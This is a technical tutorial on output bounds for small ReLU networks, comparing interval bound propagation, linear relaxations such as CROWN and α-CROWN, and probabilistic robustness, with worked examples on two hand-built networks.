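# Worst-case and expected-case output bounds for small ReLU networks

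## What an output bound claims, and what an average is taken over

An output bound for a neural network is an interval that contains the output for every input in a stated set. Researchers in neural network verification, the field that tries to prove properties of networks mathematically, compute these intervals because testing cannot cover an infinite set of inputs. Other researchers assume a probability distribution for the inputs or the network's weights and describe the average output. The two kinds of result look similar and sometimes share a name, but they support different conclusions about a given network. Small networks are useful for comparing them because a reader can check every number by hand.

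### The block and the box

The networks alternate affine layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases. A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Nearly all the difficulty of bounding the output comes from the ReLUs, because without them two affine layers would combine into one and the bound would take only simple arithmetic.

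The smallest network that has this difficulty is an affine layer, a ReLU and a second affine layer. Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training*, treat this combination as a unit, and the word "block" will mean the same thing here:

$$g(x)=a_2^\top \max(A_1x+b_1,\,0)+b_2 .$$

The input $x$ has $n$ entries. The matrix $A_1$ has $k$ rows, one for each hidden unit, and $n$ columns. The vectors $b_1$ and $a_2$ have $k$ entries each. Both $b_2$ and the output are single numbers.

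A single output is enough to compare two labels in a classifier, which computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, and this subtraction can be folded into the last layer so that the margin becomes the network's only output. The classifier prefers the correct label to that rival exactly when the margin is positive. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the verification problem as showing that the margin is positive for every input in the set.

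The set is usually a box containing all inputs that differ from a centre $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, which much of the literature calls an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If the input is an image, the box contains every image made by lightening or darkening each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. If the margin is positive on the whole box, no such change alters the label.

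Output bounds are useful outside classification too. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), also considers networks that control machines, where an output outside its limits can lock a robotic arm or command a car's throttle beyond its rating. A proven output range rules out such commands at design time. The field's annual competition now includes a wide range of such applications. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe benchmarks that include aircraft collision detection and networks that predict how to run a power grid. For the grid, the task is to show that the worst violation of the physical constraints stays within a tolerance.

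### Exact range, soundness, tightness

The exact range of a network on a box is the interval from its smallest to its largest output there. A ReLU network is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, so the network reaches both ends and every value in between. Knowing this interval would settle any question about limits or margins, but finding it is NP-hard in general, and every known algorithm can take exponentially long on bad cases. Dutta and colleagues therefore settle for an interval that contains the exact range and overshoots each end by no more than a chosen tolerance. Many faster methods also return an interval that contains the exact range, but they don't limit the overshoot.

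A sound bound is an interval certain to contain the exact range of the given network's output. If its lower end is positive, the true minimum must be positive too. If the interval straddles zero, it doesn't settle whether the true minimum is positive. This happens in practice even with perfectly robust networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the correct label's lead over its rival is always at least 0.3, but a simple sound method can only prove that the lead is at least −0.6.

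Tightness measures how close a computed interval's width is to that of the exact range. Mao and colleagues use the ratio of the exact width to the computed width, which is 1 for a perfect sound bound and falls towards 0 as the bound gets looser. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers whose exact range runs from −33 to about 18.9. Passing intervals through the network layer by layer gives a sound interval of −56 to 32, with a tightness of about 51.9/88, or 0.59.

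The ratio means little for an interval that might not be sound. An interval can have exactly the right width but be in the wrong place, and a narrow one can look excellent because it omits the outputs that matter. Running the network on a million random inputs and recording the smallest and largest outputs gives an interval that lies within the exact range but may miss its extremes. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, searches for violations by sampling and local optimisation, and its developer describes its all-clear verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each one and awarding 10 for each correct answer.

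### An adversary or random noise

A sound bound is the right tool against an adversary who knows the network and picks the worst input in the box. But nobody chooses much of the disturbance that a deployed network meets, such as sensor noise. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) asks whether any input in the region changes the prediction when there is an adversary, and how probable such an input is when there is only noise. Zhao therefore defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction at a randomly perturbed input $x'$ equals the prediction at $x$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark for this quantity, make the same distinction in *PRBench*.

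The worst case and the average case can be very far apart. In experiments that included a deep network on the ImageNet image collection, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports that classifiers tolerate random noise orders of magnitude larger than the worst-case perturbation, typically by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs. A weighted sum shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a function adds up $n$ inputs, each with the same weight $w$. An adversary who pushes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the sum by $n\varepsilon|w|$. Independent random pushes, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only $\varepsilon|w|\sqrt{n/3}$. For the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit, the two figures are $784\,\varepsilon|w|$ and about $16\,\varepsilon|w|$.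 Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyses a semi-random regime that ranges from adversarial perturbations to pure noise.

Whether the worst case or the probability of failure matters more depends on who or what supplies the input. Zhao links worst-case analysis to security and argues that in benign settings it is often enough to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. Marzari and colleagues object that under worst-case analysis the whole box fails because of one bad input, perhaps a change to a single pixel, just as it would if a large part of the box were bad. Both points seem fair, but a probability needs a distribution, which somebody has to choose, and real noise may not follow it. An attacker will not follow it either, and can search for bad inputs even when their probability is tiny.

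### Three averages

The meaning of a probabilistic bound depends on what is random. In this literature, "expected" and "probabilistic" can refer to at least three different sources of randomness, which are not interchangeable.

The weights can be fixed and the inputs random. Zhao's definition is of this type, and so is the problem that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set themselves. They take the weights of one particular network and estimate its mean output over Gaussian inputs. Following statistical physics, they call this a quenched average. A result of this kind means that the network in hand, on inputs from the stated distribution, gives a certain output on average or stays within certain limits with a certain probability. (Their accuracy guarantee is a separate matter. They average the squared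 error of the estimate over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network can be worse than the guarantee suggests.)

The weights can also be random. Theorists often study networks before training, when the weights are fresh draws from a Gaussian distribution. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest possible ratio of output change to input change in such networks. For wide networks without biases, with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers, this ratio is $d\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ up to a constant factor, with high probability, when the input change is measured by its largest coordinate. The result is worst-case over inputs and probabilistic over weights. Such results show that most networks from the stated distribution have a property, or that they have it on average, so a particular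 network may be an exception. They are even weaker evidence about a trained network, because its weights are no longer fresh draws.

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over weights instead of a single setting, so a probability over weights describes the model itself. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) concerns the probability, over that distribution, that every input in a set gives a safe output. Zhao also uses the term "probabilistic robustness", but for a probability over random inputs with the weights fixed.

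Finally, one can average over inputs and weights together, which physicists call an annealed average. The result describes the whole population of networks and inputs, and it may not equal the mean output of the particular network being studied, or even any output that network can produce.

The pooled figure can be badly misleading about single networks. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, proves this for a model in which each unit outputs +1 or −1 (so these are not ReLU networks) and all weights and biases are Gaussian. Take an input and a perturbed copy of it, and ask how strongly the two outputs vary together. The covariance over both sources of randomness splits into two terms:

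$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{both}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{networks}}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{inputs}}\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{networks}}\big(\text{mean output on the input},\ \text{mean output on the copy}\big).$$

Jonasson shows that, for a broad class of input distributions and over a wide range of depths, the covariance inside a typical network tends to zero as the width grows, so a perturbation scrambles the output almost completely. But the pooled covariance does not tend to zero. When the biases have the same variance as the weighted sums they are added to, Jonasson's formula gives a limit of about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. All of this comes from the last term, because some networks lean towards +1 on nearly all inputs and others towards −1, so two outputs from the same network tend to agree whatever the inputs were. The pooled figure therefore does not show that a single network's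 output is fairly stable under perturbation, and for a typical wide network that conclusion would be false.

Even when the network is fixed and the property concerns every input in the box, a guarantee can be probabilistic because the method uses random sampling. Marzari and colleagues estimate the ranges of hidden units from random points and attach a confidence level to the resulting bounds.

### A warning about "expected bounds"

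The best-known "expected bounds" for a ReLU block are the expected tight bounds of Alsubaihi and colleagues, which replace the ReLU with a fixed mask. They assume random weights as well as random inputs, although the name suggests a bound for a given network under random inputs. Alsubaihi and colleagues draw the entries of $A_1$ and $a_2$ from zero-mean Gaussian distributions and the input uniformly from the box, and take the mean and variance of the output over all three. Their theorem then concerns endpoints averaged over the weights. An interval is true in expectation if its average lower end is at or below that of the exact range and its average upper end is at or above that of the exact range.

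An interval can be true in expectation and still contain no output of any network in the population. For example, a population might consist of two equally likely blocks, both with $a_2=0$, one with $b_2=1$ and the other with $b_2=-1$. The first always outputs 1 and the second always outputs −1. The lower ends of their exact ranges average to 0, and so do the upper ends, so the interval from 0 to 0 is true in expectation but contains neither block's output. Alsubaihi and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their first figure that their interval does not always contain the network's outputs.

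Assuming a distribution for the inputs alone does not justify the reading that the name suggests. The ends of the exact range already account for every input in the box, so once the weights are fixed, nothing in the theorem's inequalities is random. The inequalities then reduce to ordinary soundness for that one network, which the theorem does not guarantee because it concerns averages over weights.

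### Two example networks

Two blocks will serve as test cases for every method. Both have two inputs between −1 and 1, so the box is a square with its centre at the origin and $\varepsilon=1$. All biases are zero. Example network A has three hidden units:

$$g_A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),$$

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=0,\quad b_2=0 .$$

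Example network B has two hidden units:

$$g_B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|,$$

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=0,\quad b_2=0 .$$

At the input $(0.5,-1)$, the hidden units of A receive −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The ReLU turns these into 0, 1.5 and 0.5, and A outputs $0+1.5-0.5=1$. At the same input, the hidden units of B receive −0.5 and 0.5, and B outputs 0.5.

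The pair of networks is useful because the hidden units in each depend on one another. In A, all three units respond to $x_1$, and the third enters with a minus sign, so it cancels part of what the other two add. In B, the two units can never be positive at the same time. A method that treats hidden units as if they varied independently will not account for either fact.

Averages over inputs use the uniform distribution on the square unless another distribution is named. Averages over weights are harder to relate to these networks, because their weights are small whole numbers chosen by hand. In network B, for example, the second row of $A_1$ is the exact negative of the first, which has probability zero under independent Gaussian draws.

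## Interval bounds, computed layer by layer

The simplest sound method, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts from the input box and computes one interval for each neuron, layer by layer, using only the previous layer's intervals. It applies interval arithmetic, which is much older than its use on neural networks. Later papers often take the rules from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018).

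### The rules and the block formula

For an affine layer it is easiest to describe an interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. If the inputs have centres $\mu$ and radii $r$, the layer $z\mapsto Az+b$ gives

$$\mu' = A\mu+b,\qquad r' = |A|\,r,$$

where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. Moving input $j$ by up to $r_j$ moves output $i$ by up to $|A_{ij}|r_j$, and in the worst case all these movements push the same way.

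For a ReLU it is easier to use the endpoints. The function never decreases, so an interval $[l,u]$ becomes $[\max(l,0),\max(u,0)]$.

A block needs both rules. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of ones. The hidden units receive values between

$$l=A_1x+b_1-\varepsilon|A_1|\mathbf 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=A_1x+b_1+\varepsilon|A_1|\mathbf 1 .$$

Now split $a_2$ into its positive entries $a_2^+$ and its negative entries $a_2^-$, with zeros elsewhere. The smallest conceivable output combines the lower ends of the units with positive weights and the upper ends of the units with negative weights. The largest does the reverse:

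$$L=(a_2^+)^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(l)+(a_2^-)^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+b_2,$$
$$U=(a_2^+)^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+(a_2^-)^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(l)+b_2 .$$

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses the same split for the last layer of a network of any depth.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. If the true inputs to an affine layer lie in their intervals, each weighted sum differs from its value at the centre by at most the new radius, so each true output lies in its computed interval. ReLU is nondecreasing, so if a value lies between $l$ and $u$, its ReLU lies between $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$.

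Interval bounds are quick to compute. An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the radii, and Gowal and colleagues put the whole computation at about two ordinary evaluations of the network. Slower methods therefore often start with interval bounds. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes solvers that can then tighten these intervals by solving extra optimisation problems for each neuron. The quality of the initial intervals affects how efficiently the tightening runs.

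Gowal and colleagues also recommend merging the last layer with the subtraction that gives the margin between two scores, then computing the margin's interval directly. Suppose one score is $h$ and its rival is $h+1$, with $h$ between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives [0, 2] and [1, 3], which only places the rival's lead between −1 and 3. Subtracting the formulas first gives a lead of exactly 1.

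The soundness argument assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), interval propagation is not sound in general for deployed networks, partly because the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $2^{24}$, $-2^{24}$ and 1 in that order gives exactly 1, so even a verifier that rounds outwards returns the interval [1, 1]. If the hardware instead starts by adding $2^{24}$ and 1, it rounds that sum to $2^{24}$ and ends with 0, which is outside the interval. *TorchLean* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an interval evaluator for a small class of ReLU networks. The evaluator has a soundness proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the error of 32-bit execution is treated separately.

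### The two example networks

Both boxes have radius 1, so each hidden unit's radius is the sum of the absolute values in its row of $A_1$, and every centre is 0.

| Network | Hidden unit | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1+x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | 1 |
| A | $x_1-x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | 1 |
| A | $x_1$ | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | −1 |
| B | $x_1+x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | 1 |
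| B | $-x_1-x_2$ | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | 1 |

For A, the lower end is $0+0-1=-1$ and the upper end is $2+2-0=4$, so IBP gives [−1, 4]. For B it gives [0, 4]. The exact ranges are [0, 1] and [0, 2], so the tightness is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B.

Every hidden interval in the table is exact, because some corner of the square attains each end. All the error enters at the last step, where IBP combines the units as if each could reach its extreme independently of the others. For A to output 4, the first unit would need the input (1, 1), the second would need (1, −1), and the third would need $x_1\le 0$. The lower end would need $x_1=1$ with $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both at most zero, which is impossible because they sum to $2x_1$. In B, an output of 4 would need $x_1+x_2$ to equal 2 and −2 at once. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the same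 problem in deep networks, where IBP admits combinations of neuron values that are possible individually but that no input produces together. The boxes become more conservative as depth increases, because later layers start from intervals that are already too wide.

IBP bounds can be loose even when every ReLU is linear over the whole box. On a much smaller box with centre (0.5, 0) and $\varepsilon=0.1$, all three hidden units of network A stay positive, so the network computes $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-x_1=x_1$. The exact range is [0.4, 0.6]. IBP gives the hidden units [0.3, 0.7], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6] and the output [0, 1], so the tightness is still 0.2. Shrinking the box around this centre narrows the interval without improving the tightness.

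Mao and colleagues work out when IBP is exact for two affine layers with no ReLU between them. Each input reaches each output along one path per hidden unit, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input-output pair, no two of these products have opposite signs. The products for $x_1$ are 1, 1 and −1 in A, and 1 and −1 in B, so neither network meets this condition.

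The same condition is sufficient for a ReLU block. If the products for each input agree in sign, one corner of the box puts every hidden unit at the end of its range that raises the output, and the opposite corner puts every unit at the other end. The block $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ meets the condition, and both its IBP interval and its exact range on the square are [0, 3]. But the condition severely restricts a layer with many outputs. Mao and colleagues show that, when no weights are zero, an exact two-layer linear network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs has only $2d-1$ free signs among the $d^2$ entries of its overall matrix, or 19 out of 100 when $d=10$.

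### Growth under random weights

How fast do the intervals widen in a network nobody has trained yet? Take a layer with $n$ inputs, each with an interval of width $w$. Draw the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, a common choice because it keeps the typical size of ordinary signals steady through a ReLU network. A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected width of an output interval is

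$$n\,w\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}=2\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{\pi}}\;w .$$

At $n=500$ the layer multiplies the width by about 25, and the factor varies by only about 3% from unit to unit.

The ReLU that follows undoes some of this widening. It leaves a wholly positive interval unchanged, collapses a wholly negative one to zero, and halves one that is symmetric about zero, as in all five rows of the table. On average it halves the width, because with symmetric weights and no biases, $[l,u]$ is exactly as likely as $[-u,-l]$, and their widths after the ReLU add up to $u-l$. The net factor per layer is therefore $\sqrt{n/\pi}$, or about 12.6 at $n=500$. Five such layers multiply the width by roughly 320,000, while ordinary signals stay the same size.

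Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, derive the general form of this factor, $\tfrac n2\,\mathbb E|W|$, for weights symmetric about zero. For the widely used Xavier initialisation they give $\tfrac14\sqrt n$, which is 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Such wide bounds disrupt training that relies on them, so Shi and colleagues propose Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the factor exactly 1. At $n=500$ these weights are 12.6 times smaller than the usual ones, so ordinary signals shrink by that factor at every layer. Shi and colleagues also add batch normalisation, which rescales the signals, to every layer.

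In the first layer, a unit's interval is exact however wide it is, because some corner of the box reaches each end. But very little of the box's volume is near those corners. For 1,024 inputs and Gaussian weights, *BernBRS* (2026) calculates that all but 0.006% of the volume maps into about 9% of a unit's interval.

Shi and colleagues use the word "tightness" for the width itself, whereas the ratio that Mao and colleagues study isolates the part of the growth that is error. For two linear layers the exact radius is $|W_2W_1|\varepsilon\mathbf 1$ and the IBP radius is $|W_2||W_1|\varepsilon\mathbf 1$. In the exact formula, paths through different hidden units partly cancel before anyone takes an absolute value. With $d$ hidden units and Gaussian weights, the cancelling sum grows like $\sqrt d$ and the other like $d$. Mao and colleagues give an exact expression for the ratio of the expected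 widths, which for large $d$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

or 0.056 at $d=500$. A ReLU between the layers switches off about half the units, which leaves fewer paths to cancel and raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt2$, to about 0.08. Their simulations put this factor at 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

Adding layers loosens the bounds more than widening them does. For $L$ linear layers, the ratio of exact to computed interval width is at most the two-layer value raised to the power $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$, so six layers with 500 units in each hidden layer give a ratio below 0.0002. Smaller weights don't improve the ratio, because they shrink both widths equally. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore controls the width of the intervals but does not change their relative error.

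Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, so the algebra is reliable, but the results only compare widths averaged over random weights. The ReLU version also requires a box small enough that no neuron is unstable. A neuron is unstable if its input is negative at some points in the box and positive at others.

### Tightness after training

The training method can greatly change the tightness. Mao and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At $\varepsilon=2/255$, the tightness was 0.001 after adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs an attack can find, and 0.803 after training on a loss computed from the IBP bounds. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, the figures were 0.007 and 0.977. These are local values, again for very small boxes, but on a small network for handwritten digits they differed from exact calculations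 by at most about 0.5% up to $\varepsilon=0.05$, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

However, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.0% at the smaller radius and from 69.3% to 42.2% at the larger. This fits the sign condition, since a network whose paths cannot cancel can represent fewer functions. Certification also doesn't seem to need very high tightness. SABR, which propagates only a small part of each box during training, reached a tightness of just 0.182 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, yet a more precise verifier certified the SABR network on 57.7% of test images, against 51.3% for plain IBP training. IBP is still at the core of recent certified training, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

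Width and depth have different effects after IBP training too. When Mao and colleagues varied the depth from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers. Widening a 7-layer network to as much as 16 times the standard width kept raising that share, with diminishing gains, and gradually reduced tightness.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Even if training can make IBP nearly exact, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for some very simple tasks no network makes it exact. In one such task, three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2 are labelled negative, positive and negative. A ReLU network must have the right sign around each point, and IBP must prove this for every radius below 1, so the regions come arbitrarily close to touching. No feed-forward ReLU network of any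 size meets both requirements, although a network with one hidden layer can have all the right signs.

The network's output is continuous and changes sign at −1 and 1, so it must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network takes the same value at two inputs, the IBP output bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that value. Here that value is zero, so IBP fails to prove that the output is positive at some radius below 1.

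This result depends on requiring IBP to succeed at every radius up to the midpoint. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues have a stronger theorem that holds even with gaps between the regions. The points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For any radius $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there is no such network for which IBP can prove the signs around $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, which is nine or more at $\alpha=0.5$.

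Deeper networks can make IBP bounds arbitrarily close to exact. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for any continuous function and any positive tolerance, there is a network whose IBP intervals match the function's ranges to within that tolerance. This is compatible with the three-point theorem, which rules out only an exact match. But the paper also shows that there is no efficient general way to construct these networks, because doing so would amount to approximating the function's range, which is itself a hard problem.

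Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, identify which piecewise linear functions of one variable can be computed by a ReLU network on which IBP is exact for every box. Such a network exists for every function that only rises or only falls, but Mirman and colleagues had already shown that none exists for the absolute value. Network B computes $|x_1+x_2|$, which equals $|x_1|$ when $x_2=0$, so IBP cannot be exact on all boxes for any ReLU network that computes the same function as B.

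Rewriting a function can make its IBP bounds exact on a single box. On the example square, $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-g_B(x))$ equals $g_B(x)$, and IBP gives it the exact interval [0, 2]. However, choosing the constant 2 requires knowing the true maximum.

These impossibility results concern real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that interval analysis of networks that run in floating-point arithmetic can exactly match the range of a suitably rounded target function. The three-point proof relies on continuity, which has no equivalent on a finite set of machine numbers.

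More elaborate bounds overcome only some of these limits. Baader and colleagues show that linear relaxations, which enclose each ReLU between linear functions of its input, can be exact for suitable networks computing the absolute value of one variable. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the most precise convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time is inexact for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. Dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces restores exactness, but requires analysing every piece.

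## Linear relaxation bounds and the exact range

IBP gives output intervals of [−1, 4] for network A and [0, 4] for network B, but it doesn't account for how the hidden units' values are related. A linear relaxation does, because it bounds each hidden unit with formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$, and terms can cancel when the last layer adds these formulas.

### The triangle around an unstable neuron

Suppose the input $z$ of a hidden neuron ranges over $[l,u]$. The ReLU is linear on this range unless $l<0<u$, in which case the neuron is called unstable. Only unstable neurons therefore need a relaxation.

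Between $l$ and $u$ the graph of the ReLU is a flat segment followed by a rising one. The smallest convex region containing both is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Writing $y$ for the unit's output, three inequalities describe it:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The triangle has one upper edge and two lower edges. Fast methods use a single line on each side, and any line $\alpha z$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$ is a valid lower bound. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at $z=0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows outputs up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This gap is 1 for the range [−2, 2] and 0.5 for [−1, 1].

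### Substituting backwards

The best-known methods of this kind are CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019. Both start at the output and work back towards the input. For a lower bound on a block, a unit with a positive output weight gets its lower line and a unit with a negative output weight gets its upper line. For an upper bound the choices swap. Every ReLU has then become linear, so the whole bound is one linear function $w^\top x+c$. Its minimum over the box with centre $x_0$ is

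$$w^\top x_0+c-\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j| ,$$

and for the maximum the last term changes sign.

In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer, and the sign of the accumulated weight on each neuron determines which linear bound replaces it. Drawing the triangles for a later layer requires ranges for its neurons, so the method runs once per layer, starting from that layer's neurons. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN bounds a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

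In network A, the first two units have the range [−2, 2] and the third has [−1, 1]. Their upper lines are $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$, $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+1)$. With lower slopes $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$, substitution gives

$$g_A(x)\le 2+(1-\alpha_3)\,x_1,$$
$$g_A(x)\ge \left(\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\tfrac12\right)x_1+(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,x_2-\tfrac12 .$$

On the square, the upper end is therefore $3-\alpha_3$ and the lower end is $-\tfrac12-|\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\tfrac12|-|\alpha_1-\alpha_2|$. If all slopes are 0, the interval is [−1, 3], which is already tighter than the IBP interval because $x_2$ cancels from the upper bound.

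In network B, the two upper lines are $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$ and $-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$, which add up to 2. The two lower lines add up to 0 if both ReLUs use the same lower slope. The relaxation therefore gives [0, 2], which is the exact range of $|x_1+x_2|$. The same cancellation makes the relaxation exact for B on every box, whereas IBP cannot be exact on all of them.

A has no unstable neurons on the small box around (0.5, 0), so there is nothing to relax and substitution gives the exact range, whereas IBP gave loose bounds.

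### Choosing the slopes

A poor choice of slopes can make the relaxation's bounds looser than those from plain IBP. With all slopes at 1, the lower bound for A is −2, compared with −1 from IBP. Both bounds are sound, so a careful implementation keeps the better one. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. That slope is ½ for all three units of A, and the resulting interval is [−1, 2.5].

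CROWN chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron. An obvious criterion is to minimise the area between the two lines, which gives slope 1 when $u>|l|$ and slope 0 when $u<|l|$. Zhang and colleagues report that adaptive choices improve the certified radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the method can prove robustness, by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. But area doesn't help with A, because all three ranges are symmetric about zero and every slope gives the same area. Choosing slopes one neuron at a time also doesn't account for cancellation between neurons.

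The alternative is to treat the slopes as variables and search for the best ones, which is what α-CROWN does. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write its lower bound as

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \min_{x\in\text{box}}\ w(\alpha)^\top x+c(\alpha).$$

The inner minimum has the closed form given above. Gradient ascent searches for the outer maximum, with each slope clipped to between 0 and 1 after every step. All slopes in that range give a sound bound, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound.

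For A, the upper end is tightest at $\alpha_3=1$, and the lower end is tightest at $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\tfrac14$, where both input coefficients are zero. These choices shrink the interval to [−0.5, 2]. A rule restricted to slopes 0 and 1 can't raise the lower end above −1.

For a block, the best slopes give the same bounds as a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For the lower bound, the program minimises $a_2^\top y+b_2$ over all inputs $x$ in the box and all hidden outputs $y$ inside their triangles. The two agree because $\max(0,z)$ is the largest value of $\alpha z$ over the allowed slopes, so the program computes a minimum over $x$ of a maximum over $\alpha$. The expression is linear in $x$ and in $\alpha$ separately, so the minimax theorem allows swapping the order. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can also tune the slopes used for the intermediate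 ranges, which a linear program with fixed ranges cannot do. This does not improve the bounds for a block, because its hidden ranges are already exact.

In the linear program, a ReLU with a positive output weight adds no error to the lower end, because the two lower edges of its triangle are the ReLU itself. So the lower end is exact if no output weight is negative. All the error comes from units at their upper line, which for A are the third unit at the lower end and the first two at the upper end. Both errors occur at the origin, where every unit receives 0 and the true output is 0, but the triangles let the third unit output 0.5, or the first two output 1 each.

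### The exact range of A, by cases

Three lines, $x_1=-x_2$, $x_1=x_2$ and $x_1=0$, mark where the units of A switch on or off.

- If $x_1\ge|x_2|$, all three units are on and the output is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)-x_1=x_1$.
- If $0\le x_1<|x_2|$, only one of the first two units is on. It contributes $x_1+|x_2|$, and the third unit subtracts $x_1$, which leaves $|x_2|$.
- If $-|x_2|<x_1<0$, the third unit is off and the output is $x_1+|x_2|$, which lies between 0 and 1.
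- If $x_1\le-|x_2|$, every unit is off (or exactly at zero), and the output is 0.

The output stays within [0, 1] in every case and reaches both endpoints, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the exact range is [0, 1]. Even with the best slopes, the relaxed interval is 2.5 times as wide as the exact range.

### The single-neuron barrier

Neither a better slope search nor a different pair of lines can close the gap for A. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of one ReLU over its range, so any method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region, using the same ranges, can at best match the linear program's bounds.

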